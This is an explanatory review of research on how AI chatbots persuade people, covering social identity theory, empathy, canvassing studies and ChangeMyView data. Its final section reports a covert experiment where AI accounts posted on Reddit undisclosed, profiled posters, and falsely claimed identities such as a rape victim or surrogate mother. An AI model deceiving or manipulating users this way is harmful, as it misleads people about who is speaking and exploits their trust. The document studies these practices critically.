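# How AI chatbots change people's views in online communities, and what empathy and shared identity add

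## Persuasion, empathy and shared identity: the terms and the theory

An AI chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language, usually using a large language model, a system that learns to produce replies from large amounts of text. Researchers have spent several years testing whether chatbots can persuade people, meaning change their beliefs or attitudes through a message or conversation intended to do so, and have found that they often can. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which short conversations with a chatbot shifted people's policy views, their preferences among political candidates and even their belief in conspiracy theories. On Reddit, a discussion site made up of thousands of user-run communities, researchers posted AI-written replies to people who did not know they were arguing with a machine.

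These results fit poorly with two long-standing ideas about how people change their minds. The first is that people open up to someone who understands them, and the second is that they listen to members of their own groups, such as fellow farmers or members of the same party. A chatbot, as ordinarily understood, feels nothing for the person it talks to and belongs to none of that person's groups. So either understanding and belonging matter less to persuasion than people have supposed, or a machine can supply enough of them to persuade.

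"Empathy" can mean three things that usually occur together in people. Felt empathy is sharing, or being concerned about, what another person feels. Expressed empathy is language that acknowledges another person's feelings or viewpoint, whether or not the speaker feels anything. Perceived empathy is how far the listener feels understood or cared about. A tired helpline worker, for example, can express empathy while feeling little. A chatbot can easily produce expressed empathy, and the reader may take it for felt empathy. Conversational receptiveness is similar to expressed empathy but narrower. It is a way of disagreeing that hedges claims and acknowledges the other side's view ("I can see why rent control appeals to you, though it may discourage building").

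Identity can likewise be real, claimed or suggested by style. Someone arguing about hospital pay may be a nurse, may falsely claim to be one, or may make no claim but write as nurses do, with the same abbreviations and complaints about rotas. A chatbot can only make the claim or adopt the style. These differ morally as well as psychologically, because the claim is a lie and the style need not be. Psychologists call a group that a person counts as their own an in-group, and any other group an out-group. Shared social identity is the listener's sense that the speaker belongs to one of the listener's own groups. Like perceived empathy, it depends on the listener's perception, so the definition does not exclude machines.

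### Why agreement from one's own group counts as evidence

The theory behind shared identity began with experiments on deliberately arbitrary groups. In the early 1970s the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues split participants by the flip of a coin, or told them they were "overestimators" or "underestimators" of the number of dots on a page. They then asked participants to share out points between members of the two groups. *Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory* (Hornsey, 2008) recounts that the members never interacted, the groups had no past or future, and nobody could profit from their own allocation. Participants still tended to favour their own group, and there was some evidence that they would accept fewer points for it if that widened its lead.

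Tajfel and his student John Turner built social identity theory on this. They defined a person's social identity as the part of their self-image that comes from the categories they belong to, along with the feelings and judgements attached to that membership. People want to think well of themselves and therefore of their groups, which they judge by comparison with other groups.

That explains favouritism, but not why anyone would believe a fellow member about a matter of fact or policy. Turner and colleagues took up this question in a 1987 book on self-categorization theory. In the theory, people can see themselves as human beings, as members of a group, or as individuals unlike anyone else. Which group they see themselves as part of at a given moment depends on how readily it comes to mind and how well it fits the situation. It fits when the differences between groups look large compared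 with the differences within each, and when people behave as the stereotype of their group would predict. Once people are thinking in terms of a group, they see themselves and each other less as individuals and more as examples of a prototype, a mental picture of what a typical member thinks and does. In Hornsey's account of the theory, this shift is called depersonalization.

The shift makes influence possible because it leads people to expect agreement from those who are like them in the relevant respect. Agreement from fellow members then confirms a person's view. If they disagree, one possible explanation is that the person is wrong. Disagreement from an out-group raises no such doubt, because the person expected it. Turner called this process referent informational influence. Spears (2021), in *Social Influence and Group Identity*, contrasts it with the older scheme of Morton Deutsch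 and Harold Gerard, who in 1955 separated informational influence, where people accept what others tell them as evidence, from normative influence, where people go along with a group to win approval or avoid disapproval. In that scheme, a group mostly exerts pressure. Turner made the stronger claim that an in-group's view can itself count as information and so change what a person privately believes.

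The group people identify with can change with the topic. Spears describes an experiment with discussion groups of four, each with a British man, a British woman, a Dutch man and a Dutch woman. When they debated whether British food is bad, they split by nationality, and each pair moved towards its own side's usual view. When they debated whether there should be more sport on television, they split by sex. If this carries over to chatbots, a claimed identity should help only when it is relevant to the topic.

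Spears also extends the idea to other species. In a half-joking example, someone alone in an unfamiliar forest who sees a rabbit bolt would be wise to treat that as a warning, since a tiger could eat either of them. The example matters for machines because, by that reasoning, a source need not share a listener's party, profession or even species, as long as the listener considers it a useful witness on the point at issue.

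### The test by Abrams and colleagues

Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990), in *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*, applied the theory to Solomon Asch's line task from the 1950s. In this task, a participant says which of three lines matches a fourth, after several confederates following the experimenter's script have all given the same plainly wrong answer. According to Ušto, Drače and Hadžiahmetović (2019), in *Replication of the "Asch Effect" in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, Abrams and colleagues introduced the confederates either as psychology students, the in-group, or as students of ancient history, the out-group.

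In the 1990 experiment, participants gave the wrong answer 58% of the time with an in-group majority and 8% of the time with an out-group majority. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) cite these figures in *LLMs Trust Their Own* as a human benchmark for their work on language models, and give 32% as the baseline without any group identity. However, Ušto and colleagues describe an in-group and an out-group condition but no neutral one, so 32% is more likely the average over the whole experiment than the rate for a majority without a label.

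Ušto and colleagues did run a neutral condition. Their final analysis covered 76 students in Sarajevo, who faced five confederates. The experimenter presented the confederates as Bosniaks (like most of the participants), as Serbs, or without mentioning ethnicity. Conformity was 52% with the in-group, 35% with the unlabelled majority and 16% with the out-group. The design also removes a weakness of the original, in which psychology students might have seemed better judges of a perception task than historians, since people don't generally think that ethnicity affects the ability to compare lines. However, the researchers placed students who had declared another ethnicity in the neutral group instead of assigning everyone at random, and they concede that hostile stereotypes left by the war of 1992–1995 could have driven part of the result. The differences between groups are more informative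 than the conformity rates themselves, because the rates vary over time and between countries. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 experiments with Asch's task from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s and tended to be higher in collectivist countries.

Psychologists distinguish compliance, where a person agrees in public but not in private, from acceptance, where the view becomes the person's own. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) reports that the 58% in the 1990 experiment came from answers given in public, and that the rate for private answers was 33%. Abrams and colleagues also found that privacy weakened the in-group's influence and strengthened the out-group's. Much of the contrast between the groups therefore seems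 to reflect what people will say in front of their own group rather than persuasion. Some acceptance remains, since people who do this task without a majority around them hardly ever err. Participants also reported more uncertainty after an in-group contradicted them than after an out-group did, as Turner's account predicts. Abrams and colleagues offered another explanation for the effect of privacy, which is that writing an answer down while everyone else speaks may itself make a participant feel like an outsider.

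The distinction matters for chatbots because most people talk to them alone. If shared identity works mainly when other group members are watching, a chatbot that poses as a fellow member in a private conversation should gain little from it.

### Why researchers expected empathy to help

The case for empathy comes largely from political campaigning. In deep canvassing, a canvasser talks with a voter at some length, asks for the voter's views without judging them, and exchanges personal stories about the people the issue affects. The reasoning is that people tend to respond to a bare argument on a contentious subject with a counter-argument, but if they do not feel attacked, they have less need to defend their views and can take in another person's experience.

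Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, tested the method in three field experiments, which are randomized experiments run in everyday settings instead of in a laboratory or survey. The experiments involved 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven places in the United States. In the experiment on unauthorized immigrants, conversations that offered only arguments had no effect on prejudice or policy views. Otherwise identical conversations that added the non-judgmental exchange of stories reduced hostile attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months (a standard deviation measures how widely a group's answers spread). In the other two experiments, on prejudice against transgender people, the effects were 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations. These effects are small, but the method drew wide attention because lasting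 change of any size is rare in this field.

Deep canvassing, however, combines listening with storytelling. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) separated the storytelling into three parts. Voters could recall an experience of their own that resembled an outsider's, tell a story about an outsider they knew, or hear one about an outsider's experience. Hearing about an outsider's experience, which they call perspective-getting, mattered most, and it is also the part in which the canvasser supplies the content.

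*Listen for a change* (Santoro and colleagues, 2025) tested listening more directly. Trained canvassers held video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorized immigration. The study separately randomized whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser practised attentive, non-judgmental listening. The story reduced prejudice and shifted policy attitudes, and these effects were still present five weeks later. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and process the conversation more, but it did not make the story more persuasive.

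This result is the strongest reason to doubt that empathy causes persuasion, even between humans. It does not settle the question for chatbots, because high-quality listening involves more than expressing empathy, and participants in both versions of the conversation still talked with a live person. But it shows that a warm manner can accompany successful persuasion, and improve how people feel about the persuader, without causing the change of view.

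### Arguments, and machines as social actors

The rival account attributes persuasion mainly to content. Since the 1980s, psychologists of persuasion have distinguished effortful processing, in which people weigh the arguments, from low-effort processing, in which they rely on cues such as who is speaking. In the elaboration likelihood model, one of the best-known versions, these are alternative routes, and which one a person takes depends on their motivation and ability. If chatbots persuade because they provide many relevant facts and can answer each objection, warmth and belonging add little. Later experiments on chatbots give this account considerable support.

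The canvassing results are hard for this account to explain, because arguments alone had no effect. One possible explanation is that a canvasser has only a handful of prepared points, while a chatbot can respond to the particular reason a person gives. The two accounts may also overlap. Spears notes early findings that people process messages from in-group sources more thoroughly, so shared identity might work by leading people to consider the arguments more carefully.

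Whether these ideas apply to chatbots depends on how people treat machines. Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed in the 1990s that computers are social actors, meaning that people apply the same social habits to computers as to one another. Drawing on that work, Foote and colleagues expect people to do this when a chatbot gives social cues by responding to what they said, using sociable language and appearing to empathize. On this view, users can respond to a chatbot as if it were a person even when they know it isn't. Foote and colleagues also describe an advantage chatbots have because they aren't human. People disclose more when they do not fear judgement, and a program has no social standing from which to judge them. People may therefore prefer a chatbot for some conversations.

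### How researchers measure a change of view

In most experiments, people rate a statement before and after the conversation. Suppose the statement is "Cities should charge drivers to enter the centre", rated from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). One group discusses it with a chatbot, and its average rating rises from 40 to 46. A comparison group chats about something unrelated, and its average rises from 40 to 41. The effect of the conversation is the difference between the two changes, 6 − 1 = 5 points. If the standard deviation of people's answers is 25 points, the effect is 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2 standard deviations. On a topic where people differed less, with a standard deviation of 10, the same five points would be 0.5 standard deviations. Using this common unit, researchers can compare results from a 100-point scale with results from a five-point one. The canvassing result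 of 0.08 standard deviations would be two points on the 100-point scale if the standard deviation were 25.

An average change of five points can mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one person in ten moved by 50 and the rest stayed put. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) therefore reports both the average change and how many people reversed their view. In the study, Americans who held a common misconception about economics discussed it with ChatGPT. Among those who saw no message about the chatbot beforehand, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, or 0.84 standard deviations, and 34% reversed their view completely. This does not show that the chatbot was ten times as persuasive as the canvassers, whose effect was 0.08, because the larger figure is a simple before-and-after change, measured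 directly after the conversation, in people selected for holding the misconception. Some of them would probably have answered more mildly the second time anyway.

Studies can also differ in whether they measure issue polarization, which is how extreme people's positions are, or affective polarization, which is how much people dislike those on the other side. A conversation can reduce that dislike without changing anyone's position, so measuring only positions would make it look like a failure.

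In the Reddit community r/changemyview, or ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to change it. They award a mark called a delta to comments that do, and the share of comments that receive a delta is the persuasive rate. One advantage of this measure is that people award deltas during ordinary arguments, without a questionnaire. But a delta is a yes-or-no mark, so it does not distinguish a small concession from a complete change of mind. It also comes from people who have already declared themselves open to persuasion, and they award it in public, where politeness and compliance can influence them.

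Behaviour is the most demanding measure, since people may sincerely report a new attitude but still act as before. Foote and colleagues invited Reddit users who had posted toxic comments, such as insults or threats, to talk with a chatbot, then tracked how toxic their comments were over the following month.

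## What wins arguments on ChangeMyView, and how AI-written replies differ

Kal Turnbull, then a Scottish teenager, founded ChangeMyView in January 2013 after noticing that his friends all held similar views. The forum's rules affect what researchers can learn from it. Posters must explain the reasons for their opinion in at least 500 characters and start replying to challengers within three hours. Commenters must challenge some part of the opinion or ask a clarifying question (The Next Web, 2019), so a reply that only agrees or sympathizes breaks the rules. Posters award a delta to a reply that changes their view and explain what changed it. A program called DeltaBot then confirms the delta and updates a leaderboard.

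Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, chose ChangeMyView because many people try to change the same person's mind about the same opinion, and that person identifies the attempt that worked. Researchers can therefore compare attempts while holding the poster and topic constant. The team collected every discussion from January 2013 to August 2015, about 20,600 posts and 1.26 million comments. Later studies have reused this data so often that agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it seems. One advantage of the data is that it ends years before chatbots could write a passable argument.

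### Timing, persistence and new content

Even on ChangeMyView, most posters keep their view. About 70% of discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and at least one from the poster ended without a delta. In discussions with ten or more challengers, the first two were three times as likely as the tenth to win a delta. Tan and colleagues also found an advantage for early entry among first-time commenters, so skilled regulars arriving first can't fully explain the pattern.

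Challengers who had some back-and-forth with the poster won more often, but only up to a point. Those who wrote five replies in one exchange won about once in 3,000 attempts, and none of the 129 who wrote six or more won. Posters who were easy to persuade would have awarded a delta and left the argument sooner, so this doesn't necessarily mean that persistence backfires.

Posters were also more likely to change their view when more people challenged them, though each extra challenger added less. Tan and colleagues tested whether the number of people was itself persuasive, as the majority is in Asch's line task, or whether more people just supplied more arguments. They compared exchanges of equal length that followed a single line of argument. Posters changed their view more often when one person pursued the argument than when several did, which suggests that the variety of arguments mattered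 more than the number of people.

To study wording, the researchers paired each winning line of argument with a losing one under the same post that used similar vocabulary. Longer arguments tended to win. When the researchers compared only opening replies, word count alone identified the winner in about 60% of pairs. Low overlap between the content words of a reply and those of the original post was a better predictor, presumably because winners raised considerations that the poster had not mentioned. Winning replies also had more links and calmer language, and both differences remained when the researchers cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one. Hedges such as "it could be the case" were also more common in winning replies, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after the cut. Hedging is part of conversational receptiveness, so this is only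 weak evidence that receptiveness helps win arguments.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, matched 3,016 pairs of replies from the same collection, counting only deltas that posters gave directly to a first reply. Successful replies again tended to be longer, with more links and new content. They also tended to use more assertive words, such as "certainly" and "nothing", which conflicts with advice to hedge.

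They also counted words such as "we" and "our", which can suggest that writer and reader belong together, and found no reliable link with deltas. In the original posts, rather than the replies, Tan and colleagues found that posters who stated their opinion with "I" changed it more often than those who used "we". People may hold a view more firmly when they see it as their group's, but pronouns are a crude sign of identity because "we" can mean a party, a country or everybody.

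### Knowledge, similarity and trust

In *The language of opinion change on social media*, Monti, Aiello and colleagues (2022) studied the social role of comments. They drew on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people reach agreement through shared knowledge, mutual trust and accord. Their dataset was larger than the 2016 collection, with 46,046 posts on social and political subjects and about 3.7 million comments, 38,165 of which had won deltas. Software trained on about 9,000 hand-labelled sentences scored each comment on several "social dimensions", including knowledge (facts and reasoning), similarity (shared interests, motives or outlook), trust, emotional or practical support, and group identity.

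Winning comments had higher odds than all other comments of conveying knowledge (119% higher), similarity (80% higher) and trust (65% higher). Odds are easy to mistake for probabilities. The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, so 119% higher odds is an odds ratio of 2.19.

Suppose that 15% of losing comments convey knowledge. Their odds are 0.15 ÷ 0.85 = 0.176. Multiplying by 2.19 gives 0.386 for the winning comments, and converting back gives 0.386 ÷ 1.386, or about 28%. The share has not quite doubled, although "119% higher" sounds like more than double. An odds ratio also works in the other direction. If 1% of comments without knowledge win a delta, which is close to the forum's overall rate, the same ratio implies about 2.2% for comments with it. Nearly all of the knowledgeable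 comments still fail. (Monti and colleagues adjusted their counts for comment length, so these conversions are approximate.)

The comparison group also inflates the results, because "all other comments" includes jokes, asides and one-line remarks that nobody would expect to change a mind. This probably helps to explain why comments that conveyed none of the dimensions had 77% lower odds of winning. In a regression that estimated each dimension's link with winning while holding the others constant, the odds ratios were much closer to 1: 1.22 for knowledge, 1.14 for trust, 1.11 for similarity and 1.10 for support.

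In the same regressions, the odds of a delta were about 71% lower when the commenter and the poster had both taken part in the same partisan Reddit community. This seems to contradict the theory of in-group influence. But people from the same community often agree already, which leaves less to change, and a poster would usually have to look through the commenter's history to discover the connection. Shared social identity depends on what the listener perceives, so hidden common membership does not test it. The "identity" dimension does not test it either, because it picks up talk about groups in general. One of Monti and colleagues' examples begins "They are members of their tribe", which does not imply that the writer and reader belong to the same group.

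### Stories

Deep canvassing gives some reason to expect stories to help, since hearing about an outsider's experience was its most effective part. In *Storytelling in Argumentative Discussions*, Nabhani, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2025) ran a story detector over about a million ChangeMyView comments. It labelled 5.06% of the winning comments as stories and 4.63% of the rest, an odds ratio of only 1.10. Users who often won deltas told stories slightly less than users who never won any.

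A year later, the same team reached a different answer from the same collection. In *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) had seven students label 620 posts and comments, then trained a new story detector on the labels. Comments it classed as stories had 86% higher odds of winning a delta, after controlling for comment length and for differences between individual commenters and posters. Both the detector and the statistical method had changed, so it is hard to say which one produced the new result.

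Of the story features, curiosity (how much the text leaves a reader wanting to know more about past events) had the strongest link with deltas. A focus on clearly defined characters had almost no link, with an odds ratio of 1.03. This does little to support the idea that stories persuade by making readers feel for someone. Holding a reader's attention may be enough, and a comment can do that without much of a plot.

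### Concession, empathy and refutation

The most direct evidence on expressed empathy in the forum comes from *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026), which used a language model to sort replies into ten rhetorical strategies and then tested which strategies predicted a delta. Two strategies had positive and statistically significant coefficients, conceding and compromising (+0.86) and building empathy and rapport (+0.39). Challenging the poster's assumptions and arguments (−0.37) and deflecting or changing the subject (−0.48) had negative coefficients. Because the statistical model also combines each strategy with a language model's forecast for the discussion, the signs and order of the coefficients are more informative than their size.

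*The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) reports a similar finding about refutation. Comments that mainly questioned the relevance of what the poster said were 42% less likely to change a view than comments built on causes and examples.

Freeborn and colleagues also report a small negative coefficient for logical reasoning and evidence (−0.16), whereas Monti and colleagues found that knowledge did best. Both findings can be true. Reasoning was the most common strategy in the replies Freeborn and colleagues coded, so it did little to distinguish good replies from bad ones. They also acknowledge that the label may capture a mere mention of evidence, and that language models did most of the coding with limited human checking.

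Concession has the larger coefficient of the two positive strategies, but it differs from empathy. A commenter can accept part of the poster's position in a cool tone, as in "you're right that the current system is unfair, but your remedy would make it worse". Much of what Monti and colleagues counted as similarity is also agreement of this kind, such as "I'm glad to know we agree on this". So some of the apparent benefit of warmth may come from narrowing the disagreement.

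It is also unclear whether conceding a point helps change the poster's view. A commenter who already half agrees with a post can easily concede a point and needs to shift the poster only a little. Posters can award a delta for a small revision, so such a commenter would win more often even if conceding had no effect. Monti and colleagues argue that a causal reading is defensible, partly because posters do not choose who answers them. But commenters choose which posts to answer, and they choose their tone after reading them. Tan and colleagues do not claim that any of the patterns they found are causal. In the canvassing experiment that randomly assigned good listening, it did not make the canvasser's story more persuasive, which is a reason to be careful with correlations like these.

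The posters are also unusual, because they have asked strangers to change their minds. People with firmer opinions may respond to different things, though their views can still shift. Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017), in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, showed crowdworkers short arguments on subjects such as abortion and gun control. Those who started with extreme views moved 0.43 points on average, compared with 0.51 for those who started nearer the middle.

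### AI-written replies to old posts

Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, examined what language models would write in the same discussions. They gave 13,504 social and political posts from the 2016 collection to GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with an added line saying that the model had one chance to change the poster's view. Each model wrote one reply to every post. The researchers scored these replies and the human comments with the same kind of software that Monti and colleagues had used. The posters had written years earlier and never saw the AI replies.

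Among human comments, winning comments had 84% higher odds of conveying knowledge than losing ones and 58% higher odds of conveying similarity. For example, if 15% of losing comments conveyed knowledge, about 24.5% of winning ones would.

Nearly every AI reply scored as expressing trust, often because it opened with a phrase such as "I understand your perspective". In winning human comments, trust was the second-rarest dimension. The label is misleading, because trust in the underlying theory means being willing to rely on someone's actions or judgement, whereas acknowledging their viewpoint expresses empathy. The software also doesn't distinguish who trusts whom, so it scores "you trust me" and "I trust you" the same way.

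Compared with winning human comments, the AI replies had 47% lower odds of conveying knowledge and 39% lower odds of conveying similarity. Since winning comments had 1.84 times the odds of losing ones for knowledge and 1.58 times for similarity, the AI replies conveyed both about as often as losing comments did (1.84 × 0.53 ≈ 0.98 and 1.58 × 0.61 ≈ 0.96). The AI replies differed from human writing mainly in constantly acknowledging the poster and in combining more dimensions. Some contained as many as six, while most human comments had one and about 23% had none. Dönmez and Falenska also report that the AI replies had 554% higher odds of expressing support than winning comments did. This is hard to reconcile with their appendix, where the two chat-tuned models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, express support slightly less often than human commenters as a whole.

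GPT-3.5 was also more likely than winning humans to match the kind of appeal a post made. For example, when a post expressed support, GPT-3.5's replies were 103% more likely to do so too, and when it conveyed knowledge, they were 69% more likely to do the same. Dönmez and Falenska call this matching sycophantic and link it to persuasion because human comments that match the post win more deltas, though in their own human data this held for only three of the nine dimensions.

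All three models date from 2023. Dönmez and Falenska left out GPT-4, which cost about fifteen times as much as GPT-3.5, after an automatic measure rated its arguments no more effective on a sample of 50 posts. They also used a plain prompt that did not ask for evidence. The finding about the shortage of knowledge therefore applies to early models given minimal instructions. Newer models, or the same ones with a different prompt, could easily supply more facts. Opening with an acknowledgement may be just as easy to change.

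### Bystanders' guesses about someone else's mind

Dönmez and Falenska showed crowdworkers in the United States 100 posts, each with a GPT-3.5 reply and a human comment that had won a delta, unlabeled and in random order. Three people judged each set. By majority vote, they picked the AI reply as more likely to change the poster's view in 83% of cases. They themselves agreed with 92 of the AI replies, compared with 66 of the human comments.

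All 100 human comments had changed the poster's mind, so in 83 cases the crowdworkers preferred an AI reply to one that had worked. Perhaps the AI replies would have worked too, or moved the posters further, but the crowdworkers may instead have been poor judges of what would persuade a particular stranger. Some evidence for this comes from a pilot study by Tan and colleagues, in which human judges who saw two original posts did no better than chance at telling which poster would change their mind. The judges were comparing posts rather than replies, but they too had to predict whether a stranger would be persuaded.

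Language models are not much better at predicting whether a reply will change the poster's view. Chen and colleagues had eight of them, including the much newer GPT-5.5, judge this for each human reply. Their agreement with the posters' actual decisions ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models agreed considerably more with one another than with the posters. The crowdworkers also agreed with one another, at 0.79 on a similar scale, but people can agree on what sounds persuasive and still be wrong.

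The 83% preference for AI replies also doesn't show that expressed empathy made them attractive. Dönmez and Falenska chose their 100 sets so that some AI replies combined trust with knowledge and others relied on trust alone, and the preference for AI was much the same in both. But every AI reply contained trust, so there were none without it for comparison. The crowdworkers may have liked the acknowledgement or the fluent, well-organized prose. Separating these explanations requires experiments that vary the empathy but keep the argument the same. Whether AI-written replies can win deltas is easier to test, because the posters themselves decide whether to award them. Researchers later had AI accounts post on the forum without telling the posters.

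## The covert AI experiment on ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary members. The researchers, who withheld their names, described their results in *Can AI Change Your View?*, a short draft they shared with the forum's moderators and later decided not to publish.

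### How the system chose its replies

The team's software first used a language model with web search to screen out new posts that required knowledge of events after December 2023, the earliest training-data cutoff among the models. It then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three groups, while keeping the groups similar in topic and reading difficulty.

In the Generic arm, the models received only the post's title and text. In the Personalization arm, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. Both arms used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The Community Aligned arm used only a version of GPT-4o that the team had fine-tuned (trained further) on comments that had won deltas before the experiment, to teach it the forum's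 writing style and unwritten norms.

For each post, the system generated 16 candidate replies, and another model chose the best one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content. The winning reply appeared on the forum after a random delay of at least ten minutes, typically about 15.

The experiment therefore tested the best of 16 attempts rather than a typical AI reply. Replying quickly may also have helped, since early challengers on the forum have an advantage. The Zurich team reports that its results held when it adjusted for the time between post and comment.

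### Persuasive rates in the three arms

The table gives the share of comments that won a delta in each arm of *Can AI Change Your View?*, alongside the rate for human comments. The 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of true rates that fit the data. The last column is each rate divided by the human rate, so the Generic figure is 0.168 ÷ 0.027 ≈ 6.2.

| Source of the comments | Persuasive rate | 95% confidence interval | Ratio to human rate |
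|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 6.2 |
| Personalization | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 6.7 |
| Community Aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 3.3 |
| Human members | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | 1 |

The researchers summarize these results as three to six times the human rate, which matches the rounded rates of 9% and 18% for the AI comments and 3% for human members. The best arm earned about 15 more deltas per 100 comments than human members did, but more than four in five of its comments earned none.

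The team also compared each arm with individual members who had written at least 30 comments over the previous year. The Personalization arm had a higher rate than 99.4% of these members, the Generic arm than 98.7%, and the Community Aligned arm than 88.9%. Among "experts", who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year, the figures were 98.2%, 96.5% and 75.4%. So about a quarter of the experts did at least as well as the Community Aligned arm, and a few did at least as well as the other two.

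### What the arms reveal about identity

The rate with profiling was 1.2 percentage points higher than the Generic rate. If each arm had about a third of the 478 comments analyzed, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about 7 points worse to nearly 10 points better. The experiment therefore gives no sign that profiling helped, though it was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

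Several things could account for such a small difference. The model may have guessed the attributes wrongly. Posters also have to explain their reasoning at some length, so the Generic models already had the information most useful for a reply. And a poster's age or location has no bearing on many topics.

The Personalization arm gave the models information about the reader but did not require them to present themselves as members of the reader's groups. The design also did not prevent the Generic models from claiming to be a nurse or a parent. A test of shared identity would randomly assign whether the model claims to belong to one of the reader's groups.

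The Community Aligned arm came closer, because writing like the forum's members can suggest belonging without claiming it. Its rate was 7.8 points below the Generic rate, with an interval of roughly 0.5 to 15 points under the same assumption about the size of the arms. On its face, this means sounding like a member made the replies less persuasive.

However, the Community Aligned arm differed from the Generic arm in more than style. It used a single fine-tuned GPT-4o, while the Generic arm drew its candidate replies from three models. Fine-tuning on forum comments could have changed the replies' length, facts or quality of reasoning as well as their tone. To isolate style, the team would have had to post some of the same arguments in the forum's idiom and others in plain prose. The result does show that a model can do well on ChangeMyView without special training in how its members write.

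### False identities in the comments

In many of the comments, the AI claimed personal experience of the subject. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the post in which the moderators revealed the experiment, lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specializing in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* (2025) adds one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes one that argued against a ban on paid surrogacy while claiming to have been a surrogate mother.

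Most of these claims presented the writer as someone with firsthand experience. Experience of surrogacy would give a writer authority on the subject regardless of which groups the reader belonged to. Claiming to be a veteran can create a shared social identity with another veteran, but for everyone else it is mainly a credential. Posing as a Black critic of Black Lives Matter uses identity differently, because people may give extra weight to criticism of a movement from someone they expected to support it.

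In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) measured how common such claims were. They used an archive of 1,532 comments (median length 226 words) that the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled each comment for references to identity, agreement and disagreement, and appeals to authority. The researchers reviewed 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors.

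The writer claimed an identity in the first person in 657 comments (42.9%) and referred to an identity of the other person in 707 (46.1%). Since 1,030 comments did at least one of these, 334 (about 22%) did both. Comments that openly linked the writer's identity to the poster's would be among those 334, although a writer can also match a poster's identity without mentioning it.

The 46.1% figure is probably too high. Jaidka and Ahmed define this category as references to the other person's own characteristics, but their published examples include "Teenagers", "American tourists" and "Eastern religions". The poster doesn't necessarily belong to any of these groups. The category seems to include some general talk about groups, much as the "identity" dimension did in the work of Monti and colleagues.

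Concessions or agreement appeared in 72.6% of the comments and disagreement in 93.3%, so at least 65.9% contained both. Conceding one point while contesting another resembles the strategy that Freeborn and colleagues found most strongly associated with deltas. The high rate of disagreement is unsurprising because the forum requires direct replies to challenge the post.

About three-quarters of the comments (74.8%) referred to outside sources such as laws or research, and 64.7% appealed to first-hand experience. Only 3.9% cited formal credentials. The Zurich comments appear to refer to more evidence than the older AI replies that Dönmez and Falenska collected, but the labels don't show whether the sources existed or supported the claim.

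Jaidka and Ahmed argue that this style differs sharply from how people write on the forum. In earlier studies of human counter-arguments, most comments made no appeal to authority, and the rest relied more on experience than on outside sources. But the figures for human comments come from other datasets, and Jaidka and Ahmed acknowledge that they still need to compare the AI comments with human ones from the same discussions.

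### Why the false identities cannot explain the deltas

These findings, even combined, don't show that the AI replies succeeded because of false claims about who was writing. Jaidka and Ahmed counted features of the comments but did not test which comments won deltas. The archive also doesn't identify the arm or model behind each comment, so nobody can use it to check whether false identities were more common in the arms that did well, or to confirm The Decoder's suggestion that the invented identities were part of the Personalization arm.

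Even a link between false identities and deltas would be hard to interpret. The models decided when to claim an identity, and such claims suit some posts better than others. Posing as a survivor, for example, fits a post about sexual violence better than one about tax brackets. If people who post about personal subjects also award deltas more readily, false identities would be linked to deltas even if they had no effect. The comments that claimed an identity may also have differed in other ways, such as by telling a story or giving more detail.

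The same problem applies to expressed empathy. Nearly three-quarters of the comments acknowledged or conceded something, but the team did not randomize which ones did.

### Deleted posts, the human baseline and deltas

The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it discarded the 55% that had since disappeared. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but deletion happens afterwards and may depend on what the replies said. Posters might delete a post because the discussion embarrassed them, or because they had changed their mind and saw no reason to continue.

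The published rates imply about 70 deltas among the 478 comments. In the worst case, where none of the 583 discarded posts produced a delta, the overall rate would be 70 ÷ 1,061, or about 6.6%, which is still more than twice the human rate. The discarded posts are therefore unlikely to account for the whole advantage over human members, but they could easily have created or hidden a one-point difference between Generic and Personalization.

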